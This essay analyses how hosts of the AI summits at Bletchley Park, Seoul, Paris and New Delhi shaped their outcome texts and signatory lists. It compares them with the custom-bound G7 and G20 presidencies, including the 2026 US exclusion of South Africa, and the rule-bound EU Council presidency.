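The host of an AI summit decides how many documents the meeting will produce, what kind each will be and who may endorse it. Its officials circulate the first draft and set the deadline for changes. They also need a plan for what to publish if too few governments accept the final text.

Early decisions limit later ones, since a host can keep its most demanding wording for a smaller group only if it prepares several texts. The fallback plan has mattered least so far. All four summits ended with a joint text because a host that loses a few signatures can still publish with the rest, whereas a G7 or G20 chair normally needs consensus.

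### Bletchley Park's three texts

Britain published three texts in two days, of which the Bletchley Declaration was the joint one. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the EU as supporting it. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and agreed to build shared evidence about the risks and develop policies in response. China and the United States both had to accept that wording. Other countries could still join after the summit, and New Zealand did in October 2024.

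The UK government issued the chair's summary as chair, without needing anyone else's consent, and used it to record ideas that went further than the declaration. Several participants had suggested putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Other ideas were to presume that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, to let governments test models during training, and to require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. The UK would have struggled to get 28 governments to sign up to any of these.

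The drawback is that the summary mostly leaves out who proposed what, using phrases such as "it was suggested" and "several attendees", so readers can't tell how many people supported an idea. Britain also included points that were "a priority for the UK itself, beyond its role as Chair", so the record mixes some of its own preferences with other people's views.

The statement on safety testing combined features of both kinds of text. The UK government called it a "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", but it attributes views and plans to named governments and companies. Britain could hardly have attributed views to the American government or OpenAI without checking with them first. The leaders of the same countries "acknowledged" the statement in Seoul six months later, which suggests that they accepted it as accurate.

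A chair's summary can also make an agreement sound firmer than it was, and journalists on a deadline may well read only the summary. Britain's summary said that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. In the testing statement itself, governments planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances", and tests "should" take place before and after deployment. No company promised to hold a model back.

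### Seoul's texts for leaders, ministers and companies

In Seoul the hosts prepared a separate text for each group of guests. Leaders from ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which had an annex on scientific cooperation between their safety institutes. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all of these. Sixteen companies made promises about their most advanced models.

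The ministers' statement was more specific about the dangers of AI than the leaders' declaration, although more than twice as many governments had to accept it. Ministers said that models might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

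A larger group therefore doesn't always produce a vaguer text. It probably helped that technology ministries employ people who know the subject, and that an "ambition" doesn't oblige anyone to deliver. The UK government again chose a firmer word, "commitment", for its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

China's absence from the ministers' statement is more telling than its absence from the leaders' declaration because the organisers had invited it to the ministers' meeting. But a missing name does not prove that a government objected. Brazil and Ireland had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and are not named in the Seoul ministers' statement, though the EU's endorsement covered Ireland. Mexico and New Zealand endorsed the Seoul statement after not having endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

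The hosts also chose to have a set of company promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Governments did not sign them, and the leaders only "note" them in their declaration. A company pledge lets a host get commitments from the people who build the models without asking 28 governments to agree on a rule for them. But if a company breaks its pledge, the host can do little except complain.

The organisers of a pledge can keep adding signatories after their summit. Britain kept the official list of companies, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an update on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The update added Nvidia, Magic AI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025). That brought the total to 20. Britain had no formal role in Paris, but it could still add companies to a safety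 pledge in the same week that France was finishing a text with very little about safety.

### How the wording closed in Paris

The Paris statement shows most clearly how a host drafts an outcome document, because a draft leaked and EU officials kept dated records of the negotiation.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, needed the member states' permission to endorse the summit statement. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), on 2 December 2024 ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate. National officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent comments, and the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February. The next day, in the Council of the EU's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials asked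 each government to answer "YES or NO" by noon on 6 February.

The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all the member states had agreed by that evening, after two extensions. Italy added that it might not join a planned platform for public interest AI, because it had too few details.

A host that wants the EU's endorsement therefore has to settle the wording several days early, and any serious change after that means going back to 27 governments. The timing was especially awkward for France because Donald Trump took office on 20 January, six days after EU officials had discussed their first draft. French officials had begun negotiating while Joe Biden was president but needed the new administration to sign.

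### The leaked draft and the final text

In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft statement dated 30 January. The final text, the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost identical.

| Clause | Draft of 30 January | Final text of 11 February |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Participants from "XX countries" | Participants from "over 100 countries" |
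| Scope | No stated limit | A footnote limits it to civil uses of AI |
| Priorities | Six, including access, open and trustworthy AI, innovation, work and sustainability | Unchanged |
| Public interest platform | "Founding members" have launched it | A footnote names nine founding countries |
| Energy and jobs | An observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on work | Unchanged |
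| Global governance | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel | One added footnote, on an earlier UN summit process |
| Safety | Praise for the first two summits, and a promise to keep addressing risks to information integrity | Unchanged |
| Follow-up | Four other AI events to look forward to | Unchanged |

The footnote about founding countries helped with the kind of doubt Italy had raised. It made clear that a government could sign the statement without joining the platform, which is what Italy did.

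In a sentence about governance in the January draft, governments took note of discussions in other international forums. The version that EU governments received on 7 February, in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), replaced this with "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." The final text restored the January wording. So France could still make a small change after the EU had approved the text, though the records do not explain why it made this one.

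Abhishek Singh of India and Henri Verdier of France published the mapping separately, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, which they issued in their own names. They had chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, which met for seven months to map what AI governance covers and where it is needed. Perhaps some governments didn't want to endorse the map, or perhaps the chairs had always planned a separate text. Either way, the chairs could publish it without collecting 60 signatures.

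Critics had several days after the leak to ask for changes, but they got none. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it a wasted opportunity. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a research organisation, was more positive about parts of it, calling the energy observatory an "important step forward".

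The most serious omission from the Paris text was the work on risk thresholds. In Seoul, France and the other countries' ministers had planned to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the text contains neither proposals nor a new date for them. The omission was probably deliberate, since the French envoy Anne Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. French officials controlled the draft, so they could leave the subject out without persuading anyone to cancel the work.

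### The American and British refusals

According to RUSI, the Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had stipulated that the statement must not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

The final text has nothing on existential risk, but neither did the January draft, so France may not have had to give anything up. France did not give way on the other two points. It kept "Sustainable" in the title, and it kept the energy observatory and the support for a UN dialogue on AI in the text. Removing all of that would have meant rewriting much of a statement that the EU had already approved, and France might have lost other signatures.

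The American government did not immediately give a formal reason for refusing to sign. It came closest when Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

Britain gave different reasons. A spokesperson said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the prime minister's office said Britain had not been able to agree to every part of the text and would sign only what was in its national interest, but did not say which parts it objected to.

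If both governments meant what they said, no single edit would have satisfied both of them. A fuller section on global governance would have met one of the British complaints but made the text harder for the Americans to accept. Many people suspected that Britain was just following the United States. The Guardian reported that the prime minister's spokesperson denied this and claimed not to know the American position. It also quoted a Labour MP who thought Britain had little room "but to be downstream of US".

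Britain did sign two smaller texts in Paris, on sustainable AI and on cybersecurity. When a host offers several documents, a reluctant guest can sign some of them and present its refusal as a disagreement about one text. Britain also joined a coalition for sustainable AI by signing, which makes opposition to sustainability a less likely explanation for its refusal.

### How France presented and counted the result

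France presented the outcome as broad agreement. The Élysée, the French president's office, published the statement with a list of supporters and did not mention who had refused. The statement opens by referring to participants from "over 100 countries", which a hurried reader could easily take for the number of countries that agreed rather than the number that attended. Agence Europe reported that President Macron called for a "framework of trust" for AI. France and India could also point to China's signature, which few Western governments could take for granted. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, noted that the co-hosts had secured Beijing's support but not that of London or Washington.

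Sources give 58, 60 or 61 signatories for the Paris statement. The first two totals are easy to explain. The Élysée numbered 58 countries, but it listed Estonia twice and left out Cambodia. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada corrects both mistakes, so the count is still 58. It also lists the EU and the African Union Commission, which brings the total to 60.

The figure of 61 is less certain. Dawn reported 61 signatories, while Sunil Abraham's reference page gives the number of countries as 61. According to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), the Élysée said on 11 February that more countries might still sign, so the higher total may include a country that signed later. It may also include an international organisation.

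The Élysée's own list is longer than any of these totals, with 73 entries, because France let 15 institutions and other organisations sign alongside the governments. They include the UN, the OECD, the university Sciences Po, the AI company Hugging Face and BEUC, a European consumer group. At Bletchley Park, only governments and the EU had joined the declaration. Sciences Po's signature makes the list look more inclusive without committing anybody to a policy.

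### India's closed text and open list

India seems to have finished the wording well before the New Delhi summit and then spent the last days collecting endorsements. By mid-January 2026, EU member states had the Commission's plan to enter discussions, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). On 10 February they received a revised draft, which is in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The published text differs from that draft only in small corrections, such as fixing the phrase "In complimentarily with". The draft lists the endorsing countries at the end as placeholders, "A", "B" and "C".

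On 20 February, the last scheduled day, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "huge consensus" on the declaration but would not give details. He already had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The declaration was still unpublished the following afternoon, but by that evening the public broadcaster's News On AIR had reported its adoption in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

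The delay helped India. A hesitant government could see more countries join and decide that staying out would look odd. It also left critics, who had attacked a leaked draft in the days before the Paris summit, without an official text to quote before the ministers left.

Totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because they were counted on different days. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, which officials added together to get 88, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The final figure is therefore 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Lists that give 87 or 88 countries probably date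 from the days in between.

### What the New Delhi wording gave up

The declaration commits governments to very little. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times. Governments "take note" of six sets of initiatives, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy. In diplomatic language, taking note of something means acknowledging that it exists without approving it.

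India had called one of its seven themes "Safe & Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The words "safety", "risk", "governance" and "human rights" do not appear in the declaration. On the dangers of AI, governments agreed only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

Two of the three subjects that the United States had reportedly objected to in Paris, existential risk and the UN, are also absent. The third, the environment, remains mainly as a call for energy-efficient systems, which a business-minded government can accept as a way to save money. The United States signed, but nobody has published evidence that it asked India for these changes. Indian officials may have guessed what it would accept after it declined to sign the Paris statement.

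Brookings saw the American endorsement as a possible sign of openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, had told the summit that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. On the same day, the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) presented the EU's endorsement as a way to strengthen global AI governance. The United States and the EU could both sign because the declaration did not address global governance. Russia and Ukraine also endorsed it, as did Israel and Iran.

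Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its position a year earlier, when it refused the Paris statement, saying it had too little on governance and national security. The text Britain then endorsed has nothing on governance and one general paragraph on secure AI. British officials may have thought a weaker text was safer to sign because it committed them to less. But the change makes their explanation in Paris less convincing, and it fits the suspicion that Britain prefers not to sign what the United States has refused.

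Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, took the wide support as a bad sign, calling the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and its agenda "AI-industry approved", according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, found the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and thought it mattered most that there were any at all. Kak's argument is stronger on the wording, since a government could endorse the whole text and change nothing. Russell's view depends on later hosts using the long list of endorsers to ask for more, and no host has yet had the chance.

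It is also unclear how many signatories India would have lost with a stronger text. Most of the countries that signed in New Delhi but not in Paris were not American allies waiting to see whether the United States would sign. Bhutan, Bolivia and Botswana might well have accepted a sentence about safety. If so, India weakened the text to gain a few signatures, above all the American one, and the other new countries would have signed anyway.

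India also had more definite documents for guests who wanted them. On 20 February, the United States and India signed a declaration in which they promised an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". Frontier AI companies and Indian developers made two voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. One is to work together on evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*.

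In New Delhi the host asked companies for data about the economy, whereas the hosts in Seoul had asked them when they would refuse to release a dangerous model. Economic data could be very useful to a labour ministry, and it is much easier for a company to provide.

### What a host can write alone

The four summits' main texts differ most on the risks of the most advanced AI, what governments have to do afterwards, and when they will meet again.

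| Text | Risks of the most advanced AI | Follow-up duties | Next summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control | Build shared evidence, develop national policies and support a research network | To meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Weapons and loss of human oversight, in the ministers' statement | Link safety institutes, and aim for proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | France named as the next host |
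| Paris, 2025 | None described | Set up observatories on energy and work, and support the UN dialogue | Not mentioned, though four other events are |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None described, only "potential security aspects" | None with a deadline | Not mentioned |

The growing number of signatories probably does not explain the change. All 28 countries behind the Bletchley Declaration accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023. Of these, 22 signed the Paris statement and 26 endorsed the New Delhi one, both of which the hosts had drafted without the word. Some governments had changed their views in the meantime, most obviously the United States, but it is unlikely that more than 20 had all done so.

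A better explanation is that governments rarely refuse a text because of what it leaves out. A minister can threaten not to sign until a sentence is removed, but the threat is weaker when the aim is to add one, because refusing a harmless declaration looks petty and loses goodwill with the host. At the Paris summit, Britain publicly complained that the declaration was too thin and refused to sign it. No other government is known to have done this at a summit, and the host published the declaration anyway.

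The host can therefore leave a subject out on its own, but it has to negotiate to include one. Powerful guests can also get wording removed if the host wants their signatures enough, so a single declaration for everyone tends to lose its most demanding parts. The United States did not sign France's declaration, which kept its wording on the UN and the environment, but it signed India's, which mentioned neither the UN nor safety.

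A host that wants to include something contentious has to put it in another document. The host can record the idea in a chair's summary, as Britain did with the off-switch, though nobody else is then responsible for it. It can also ask a smaller group of governments or a few companies to agree to the idea, which requires only their consent. The host alone decides whether to try either approach, what the first draft contains and how to announce the result.

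## What a G7 or G20 presidency can and cannot change

Like the AI summits, the G7 and the G20 have no charter and no permanent secretariat. But they have settled members and long-standing habits, so they give some idea of how far membership and habit can restrain a host without written rules. The United States, which holds the G20 presidency in 2026, has broken with several of these habits.

### Members, sherpas and inherited groups

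The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada, and the EU also takes part. The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and national leaders began meeting in 2008, during the financial crisis. Its 21 members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, which joined in 2023 and is the only member added since the G20 began.

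At G20 leaders' request, the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025) assessed the forum's first full cycle of presidencies, which ended that year. It explains that the presidency moves each year between five regional groups of countries, under principles that leaders agreed in Cannes in 2011. A president therefore cannot pick its successor. Britain will follow the United States in 2027, and South Korea will follow Britain.

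The G20 prepares its summits in two tracks. Finance ministries and central banks run one, and the leaders' sherpas run the other. In each track, working groups of officials draft proposals on subjects such as tax or health. Ministers usually meet to settle what they can, and the sherpas then negotiate the text that leaders will adopt.

A new president inherits these working groups. Germany set one up on health in 2017, Argentina on education in 2018, Saudi Arabia on tourism in 2020, Italy on culture in 2021 and Brazil on research in 2024. Later presidents kept them all, and by 2025 there were 21 groups, 15 of them in the sherpa track. One government called this "inflationary inertia". Leaders can still ignore a group that survives. The tourism group kept meeting, but the leaders' declarations of 2022 and 2024 mentioned none of its results.

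The troika of past, current and next presidents is supposed to carry work from one year to the next. Leaders made it a formal arrangement at the Cannes summit.

### What a president normally decides

A G20 presidency cannot change the forum's name, but it can choose the year's priorities. Many members told the South African reviewers that even a stronger troika should respect each presidency's right to set its own agenda.

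By custom, members are entitled to attend, and the president invites only the guests. In 2010 the members agreed to limit guest countries to five, at least two of them African. Presidents have not always kept to this limit, and South Africa had nine guest countries during its presidency.

A joint G7 or G20 declaration needs consensus, so in principle one member can block a sentence that all the others want. The host of an AI summit can keep the sentence and publish the statement without the signatures of countries that object, as France did with its Paris statement.

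The G7 works much the same way, with fewer governments. The presidency rotates among the members each year, sherpas negotiate the texts, and the presiding country chooses the priorities and guests.

### France's G7 at Évian

France chose its guests freely when it hosted the G7 summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. It involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partner countries, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It also invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and Mistral, along with several start-ups. Leaders met technology executives at a working lunch to discuss regulation, networks and AI infrastructure.

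Tanner and colleagues call the invitation to the executives unprecedented and see it as continuing the approach France took at its own AI summit. France could invite them despite the group's fixed membership because they came as guests and took no government's seat. France could also have invited South Africa, which the United States was keeping out of the G20 that year, but South Africa was not among the partner countries, and the reason isn't clear from the list alone.

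The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer digital space for minors. They promised AI systems suited to the user's age and coordinated action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Separate declarations help a president who needs consensus, because a dispute over one subject need not hold up the other texts.

A G7 president inherits work from earlier presidencies, but that work may not appear in the leaders' declarations, where it would carry the most political weight. Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort on advanced AI, in 2023. It includes a scheme for AI developers to report on how they manage risks. Officials carried on with this work under later presidencies, as is customary. The reporting scheme was updated in May 2026, around the time of the G7 technology ministers' meeting, but the leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

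### How members rate continuity

The South African G20 Presidency also asked members how well work carries over from one year to the next. It ran an online survey from 9 May to 16 June 2025, and 20 of the 21 members and seven of the nine guest countries replied. Sherpas then met in late June to discuss the issues, and an advisory panel that included several former sherpas gave its views.

| Question to members | Result |
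|---|---|
| Is the current level of informality appropriate? | 80% agreed |
| Have the rotating presidency and troika been effective in following up past commitments? | 45% agreed, 40% were neutral, 15% disagreed |
| Are the conventions for handing over the presidency effective? | 45% agreed, 40% were neutral, 15% disagreed |
| Is the number of working groups in the sherpa track adequate? | 80% were dissatisfied |
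| Are the current arrangements for inviting guest countries appropriate? | 35% agreed |

Each member's answer counts for five percentage points, so "45 per cent" means nine governments. The survey measures opinions, not what happened to the agenda, and most of the members that replied take turns as president and benefit from the freedom that role gives them. A majority said too little continuity was one reason for a recent decline in the G20's effectiveness, yet four out of five were happy with the informality that allows this discontinuity.

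The G20's work on the digital economy roughly illustrates how habit and the host's preferences combine. China set up a task force on the subject in 2016, and Italy turned it into a working group in 2021. The subject stayed on the agenda under all ten presidencies from China's to South Africa's, but each host decided how prominent to make it, and six made digital issues one of their overarching priorities.

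Work on AI shows the same mixture. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from the OECD's, and three-quarters of the members surveyed considered them a milestone. In 2025, South Africa created a temporary task force on AI and data governance. Unlike a standing group, which continues by default, the task force will resume only if a later presidency revives it.

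A separate review of the finance track found that members credited the co-chairs of its working groups with keeping projects going over several years. Some governments wanted co-chairs in the sherpa track too.

### Washington's smaller agenda

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025 and promised to return the group to its "core mission" of economic growth. The US State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) named three themes: less regulation, affordable and secure energy supply chains, and new technologies. Two days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced four working groups in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025). Each theme got a group, and the fourth was to look for common ground on trade, according to the South Asian Herald.

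The finance track continued with a smaller workload. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Trump’s 2026 G20 Agenda* reports that the United States planned a single meeting of finance ministers and cut most of the engagement groups, through which businesses, trade unions and others send the G20 their views. The Star's *US hollows out G20 agenda* (2026) reports that by July, unnamed sources were describing the leaders' summit as a "backdrop" for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

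The other governments had asked for some of this. Nearly all wanted fewer working groups, and most wanted fewer priorities. The review had recommended that presidents pause or restructure groups after discussion among the sherpas, but Rubio announced the new structure 12 days before the first sherpa meeting. Members had often named climate, health and development as areas where the G20 was useful, but Rubio dismissed "ideological preoccupations around green energy", and none of the three themes covers health.

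So the United States could shrink the agenda without the other members' agreement. Earlier presidencies could probably have done the same, but they had less reason to, because closing a working group annoys the ministries that value it, while keeping it open requires little more than some meetings.

### South Africa's missing invitation

The conflict between the United States and South Africa began during South Africa's G20 presidency. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and offered to send an embassy official to receive the presidency from President Cyril Ramaphosa. South Africa considered the official too junior for a ceremony with its president. The handover took place later at the foreign ministry, according to the South African Presidency's *President Cyril Ramaphosa Notes US statement on South Africa’s G20 Participation* (2025).

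On 26 November Trump announced that South Africa would not receive an invitation to the 2026 summit. *Statement by US President Donald Trump on Truth Social* (Trump, 2025) accused its government of ignoring killings of Afrikaners and seizures of their farms. *Why the Trump administration has barred South Africa from the G20 summit* (Naharnet, 2026), an Associated Press story, calls the American claim of a genocide against white farmers baseless and notes that no land has been taken under the expropriation law Trump had cited.

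Rubio also wrote that South Africa, while running the G20, had ignored American objections to joint texts, blocked American proposals and published the identities of American negotiators. He argued that its economy was no longer among the world's 20 largest.

On 4 December the American government told South Africa that it could not take part in any G20 event that year, including meetings of sherpas, working groups and ministers as well as the summit. *SA formally asks fellow G20 members to object to its exclusion* (Fabricius) quotes the diplomatic note in which South Africa described this message to the other members.

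South Africa's own response changed within a week. Ramaphosa at first said his government would not lobby the other members to put pressure on Washington, according to Business Day's *Ramaphosa and Lamola condemn exclusion from G20 by US* (2025). But in its note of 10 December, the government more or less did so, asking them to object and to put the matter on the agenda of the first sherpa meeting.

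### Kept out, but still a member

The United States has kept South Africa out of G20 meetings without removing it from the G20. Rubio limited the exclusion to "our presidency" and promised South Africa a seat once it had made what he called tough decisions. Trump went further in his post, saying the country was not worthy of "Membership anywhere", but no G20 decision followed. South Africa says it is still a full member and will attend the next summit, in Britain.

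The G20 has no written procedure for expelling a member. Zane Dangor, South Africa's sherpa, told Fabricius that members "can only be uninvited through consensus", and said that most sherpas had promised to raise the breach of that norm. He had also argued that a meeting without South Africa would be only a meeting between the United States and some G20 countries, not a G20. His argument is weaker because the other members did not act on it.

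The United States excluded South Africa from the G20 sherpa meeting in Washington in mid-December 2025. According to a source in Daily Maverick's *Several G20 members privately objected to the US excluding SA*, the EU, the African Union, Germany, France, Britain, China, Canada, Brazil and several others had all said that South Africa should be there. The newspaper could not independently confirm which governments had spoken. The American sherpa reportedly replied that the decision was final, although someone close to the German delegation thought it was still open. Every other member still attended, according to the American statement in Channel Africa's *G20 Sherpa meeting was a success*.

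Two earlier disputes over Russia help explain why the objections failed. In 2022 President Biden wanted Russia out of the G20 after it invaded Ukraine, but Indonesia, which held the presidency, chose to keep the custom that members attend by right and invited Russia anyway. In 2014 Russia was due to host what was then the G8 in Sochi. After it annexed Crimea, the seven other leaders jointly suspended its participation and met in Brussels instead.

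Members can therefore override a host only by jointly refusing to attend, which is much harder to do against the United States than it was against Russia. A government that stayed away would have given up a year of access to the Trump administration to defend another country's seat.

The Europeans did threaten a smaller boycott in 2026, over Russia. When foreign ministers met in Atlanta at the end of October, European diplomats said they would avoid or walk out of the group photograph if it included Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. Rubio cancelled the photograph, according to *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues* (Lee, 2026). The threat worked because the Europeans risked little by making it and the host gave up little by accepting it. At the same meeting, members were still objecting without effect to South Africa's exclusion, ten months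 after the sherpas had first raised it.

### A troika that one president could drop

South Africa should have spent 2026 in the troika with the United States and Britain, but Washington announced that it would do without a troika during its presidency. At the December meeting, the US sherpa said that the United States would instead consult Britain and South Korea, which hold the next two presidencies.

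Under this arrangement, Britain and South Korea can still prepare for their own years, but the United States has no formal channel to the government that ran the G20 before it. How much was lost is debatable, since even before this, fewer than half the members thought the troika was good at following up old commitments. *The US G20 Presidency*, from the South African institute SAIIA, takes the loss more seriously. It treats the ban as a precedent for future presidents and questions whether the troika can still ensure continuity.

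In January 2025, before the United States suspended the G20's troika for a year, Velasco and colleagues recommended a troika for the AI summits. G20 leaders had endorsed their troika at a summit 14 years before the suspension, yet one government could suspend it just by telling the others. A troika of AI summit hosts would depend just as much on the current host's goodwill, unless the participating governments gave the troika control of something the host needed, such as a shared budget.

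### When members can't agree on a text

Consensus should protect members better than any other custom, because each of them can refuse its consent. But it can fail, as it did at the Johannesburg summit, where the leaders who came adopted a declaration without the United States, which had boycotted the summit and did not sign the text (Africanews, 2025).

South Africa and its supporters could say that everyone present had agreed. SAIIA takes this view and argues that the declaration proved a state can't veto the proceedings by staying away. The American sherpa complained in December that South Africa was celebrating the text as consensual even though the United States had objected to it. Both readings of "consensus" are reasonable, and the G20 has no charter or arbiter to settle the matter. A president who adopts the South African reading has almost as much freedom as the host of an AI summit,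 at least when the objector is absent.

Presidents who accept that they lack consensus usually publish a summary in their own name. The Atlanta meeting, for example, ended on 31 October 2026 without a joint communiqué, and Lee reported that Rubio would release a chairman's statement instead. The ministers were divided over the war in Ukraine, the war with Iran, American tariffs and the South China Sea. Diplomats said that a chairman's statement had long been the plan, so the lack of a communiqué was more an early decision not to seek one than a last-minute failure to agree.

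### The position before Miami

The leaders' summit is due on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a golf resort near Miami that the president's family owns. As of 8 December, South Africa was still barred. Trump had invited President Putin, but Lavrov was expected to represent Russia, according to *South Africa, Ukraine, UN* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post.

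The United States also left out the UN secretary-general and the heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. The IMF's managing director had attended every G20 leaders' summit since taking office in 2019, according to Reuters' *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Nearly all members had told the South African reviewers that the three organisations should stay involved. Unlike South Africa, these organisations are not G20 members, so leaving them out broke with past practice but did not exclude a member.

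Rubio expected 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. The total is right if there are 14 observers and he counted the EU and the African Union as countries, along with the 18 national members. That is a long guest list for a presidency that wanted a leaner G20. It is also well above the old limit of five if all the observers count as guest countries.

| | South Africa, 2025 | United States, 2026 | Britain, 2027 |
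|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Johannesburg, November | Miami, 14–15 December | Manchester, 27–28 November |
| Working groups | 21, plus three temporary task forces | Four announced | Not yet known |
| Absent member | United States, by choice | South Africa, by the host's decision | South Africa says it will attend |
| IMF and World Bank heads | Both attended | Not invited | Britain plans to invite them |

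### What custom protected

South Africa had a customary right to attend, but the United States excluded it from every meeting. That right existed only because earlier hosts had respected it, and the United States controlled the venues, the invitations and entry to the country. The United States also dropped the troika and most of the working groups, which were customary too.

South Africa has so far kept its G20 membership, which matters more over several years than attending one year's meetings. A single host can exclude a country from meetings during its presidency, but keeping that country out permanently would require each new host to agree. Britain, which holds the presidency next, was among the governments that reportedly objected in December 2025.

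The United States has also been unable to add a member. Rubio wrote that Poland would "assume its rightful place in the G20", but Poland attended the first sherpa meeting as a guest. It was still a guest in Atlanta, where diplomats said that Russia opposed its membership. A host can include a country for a year, but the other members don't have to keep it in the group afterwards.

The order of presidencies has held too. Washington could not hand the G20 to a friendlier successor, and Britain, next in line, already plans to bring back the heads of the IMF and World Bank and to work on sovereign debt. Nobody has a guaranteed seat at the AI summits, so a government left out of one would have to hope that the next host invited it.

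## Presidencies bound by written rules

When the United States kept South Africa out of the G20's meetings, South Africa could appeal only to custom. Governments in the EU Council, the UN climate conferences, APEC and the UN's dialogue on AI can cite written rules. These range from a treaty article to a manual for hosts, and some bind the chair much more tightly than others.

### Six months in charge of the EU Council

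Under Article 16(9) of the Treaty on European Union, member states hold the presidency of the Council "on the basis of equal rotation". Governments don't bid for a turn, and the country holding the presidency can't pass over the next in line. As an exception, the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, chairs meetings of foreign ministers.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 1 December 2009 adopting the Council's Rules of Procedure* (2009) requires three countries in a row to share an 18-month programme, which they draft with the European Commission and submit to ministers for endorsement. Each country then chairs for six months. At least a week before its term begins, it must set out draft agendas for all the meetings it plans. Bulgaria did this for the first half of 2018 in a document that the Council circulated.

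Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, and a proposal usually takes longer to pass than the six months a presidency lasts. A new presidency therefore spends much of its term on proposals it did not choose.

The rules are strictest about the agenda of each meeting. The president draws up a provisional agenda and sends it out at least 14 days ahead. If a member state or the Commission requests an item at least 16 days ahead and supplies the documents, the president has to include it. Britain kept bias and job losses off the agenda at Bletchley Park, which would be very hard for a president to do under this rule. Ministers adopt the agenda when they meet, and adding a new item at that point requires unanimity, so a president can't surprise the others with one.

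A presidency can still decide how much time each subject gets. It may leave an item that another government has forced onto the agenda until seven in the evening, when ministers are leaving for the airport. It can add meetings and must cancel any planned meeting that is "no longer warranted", which leaves it some room for judgement. Its officials also chair most of the working parties where governments negotiate the details.

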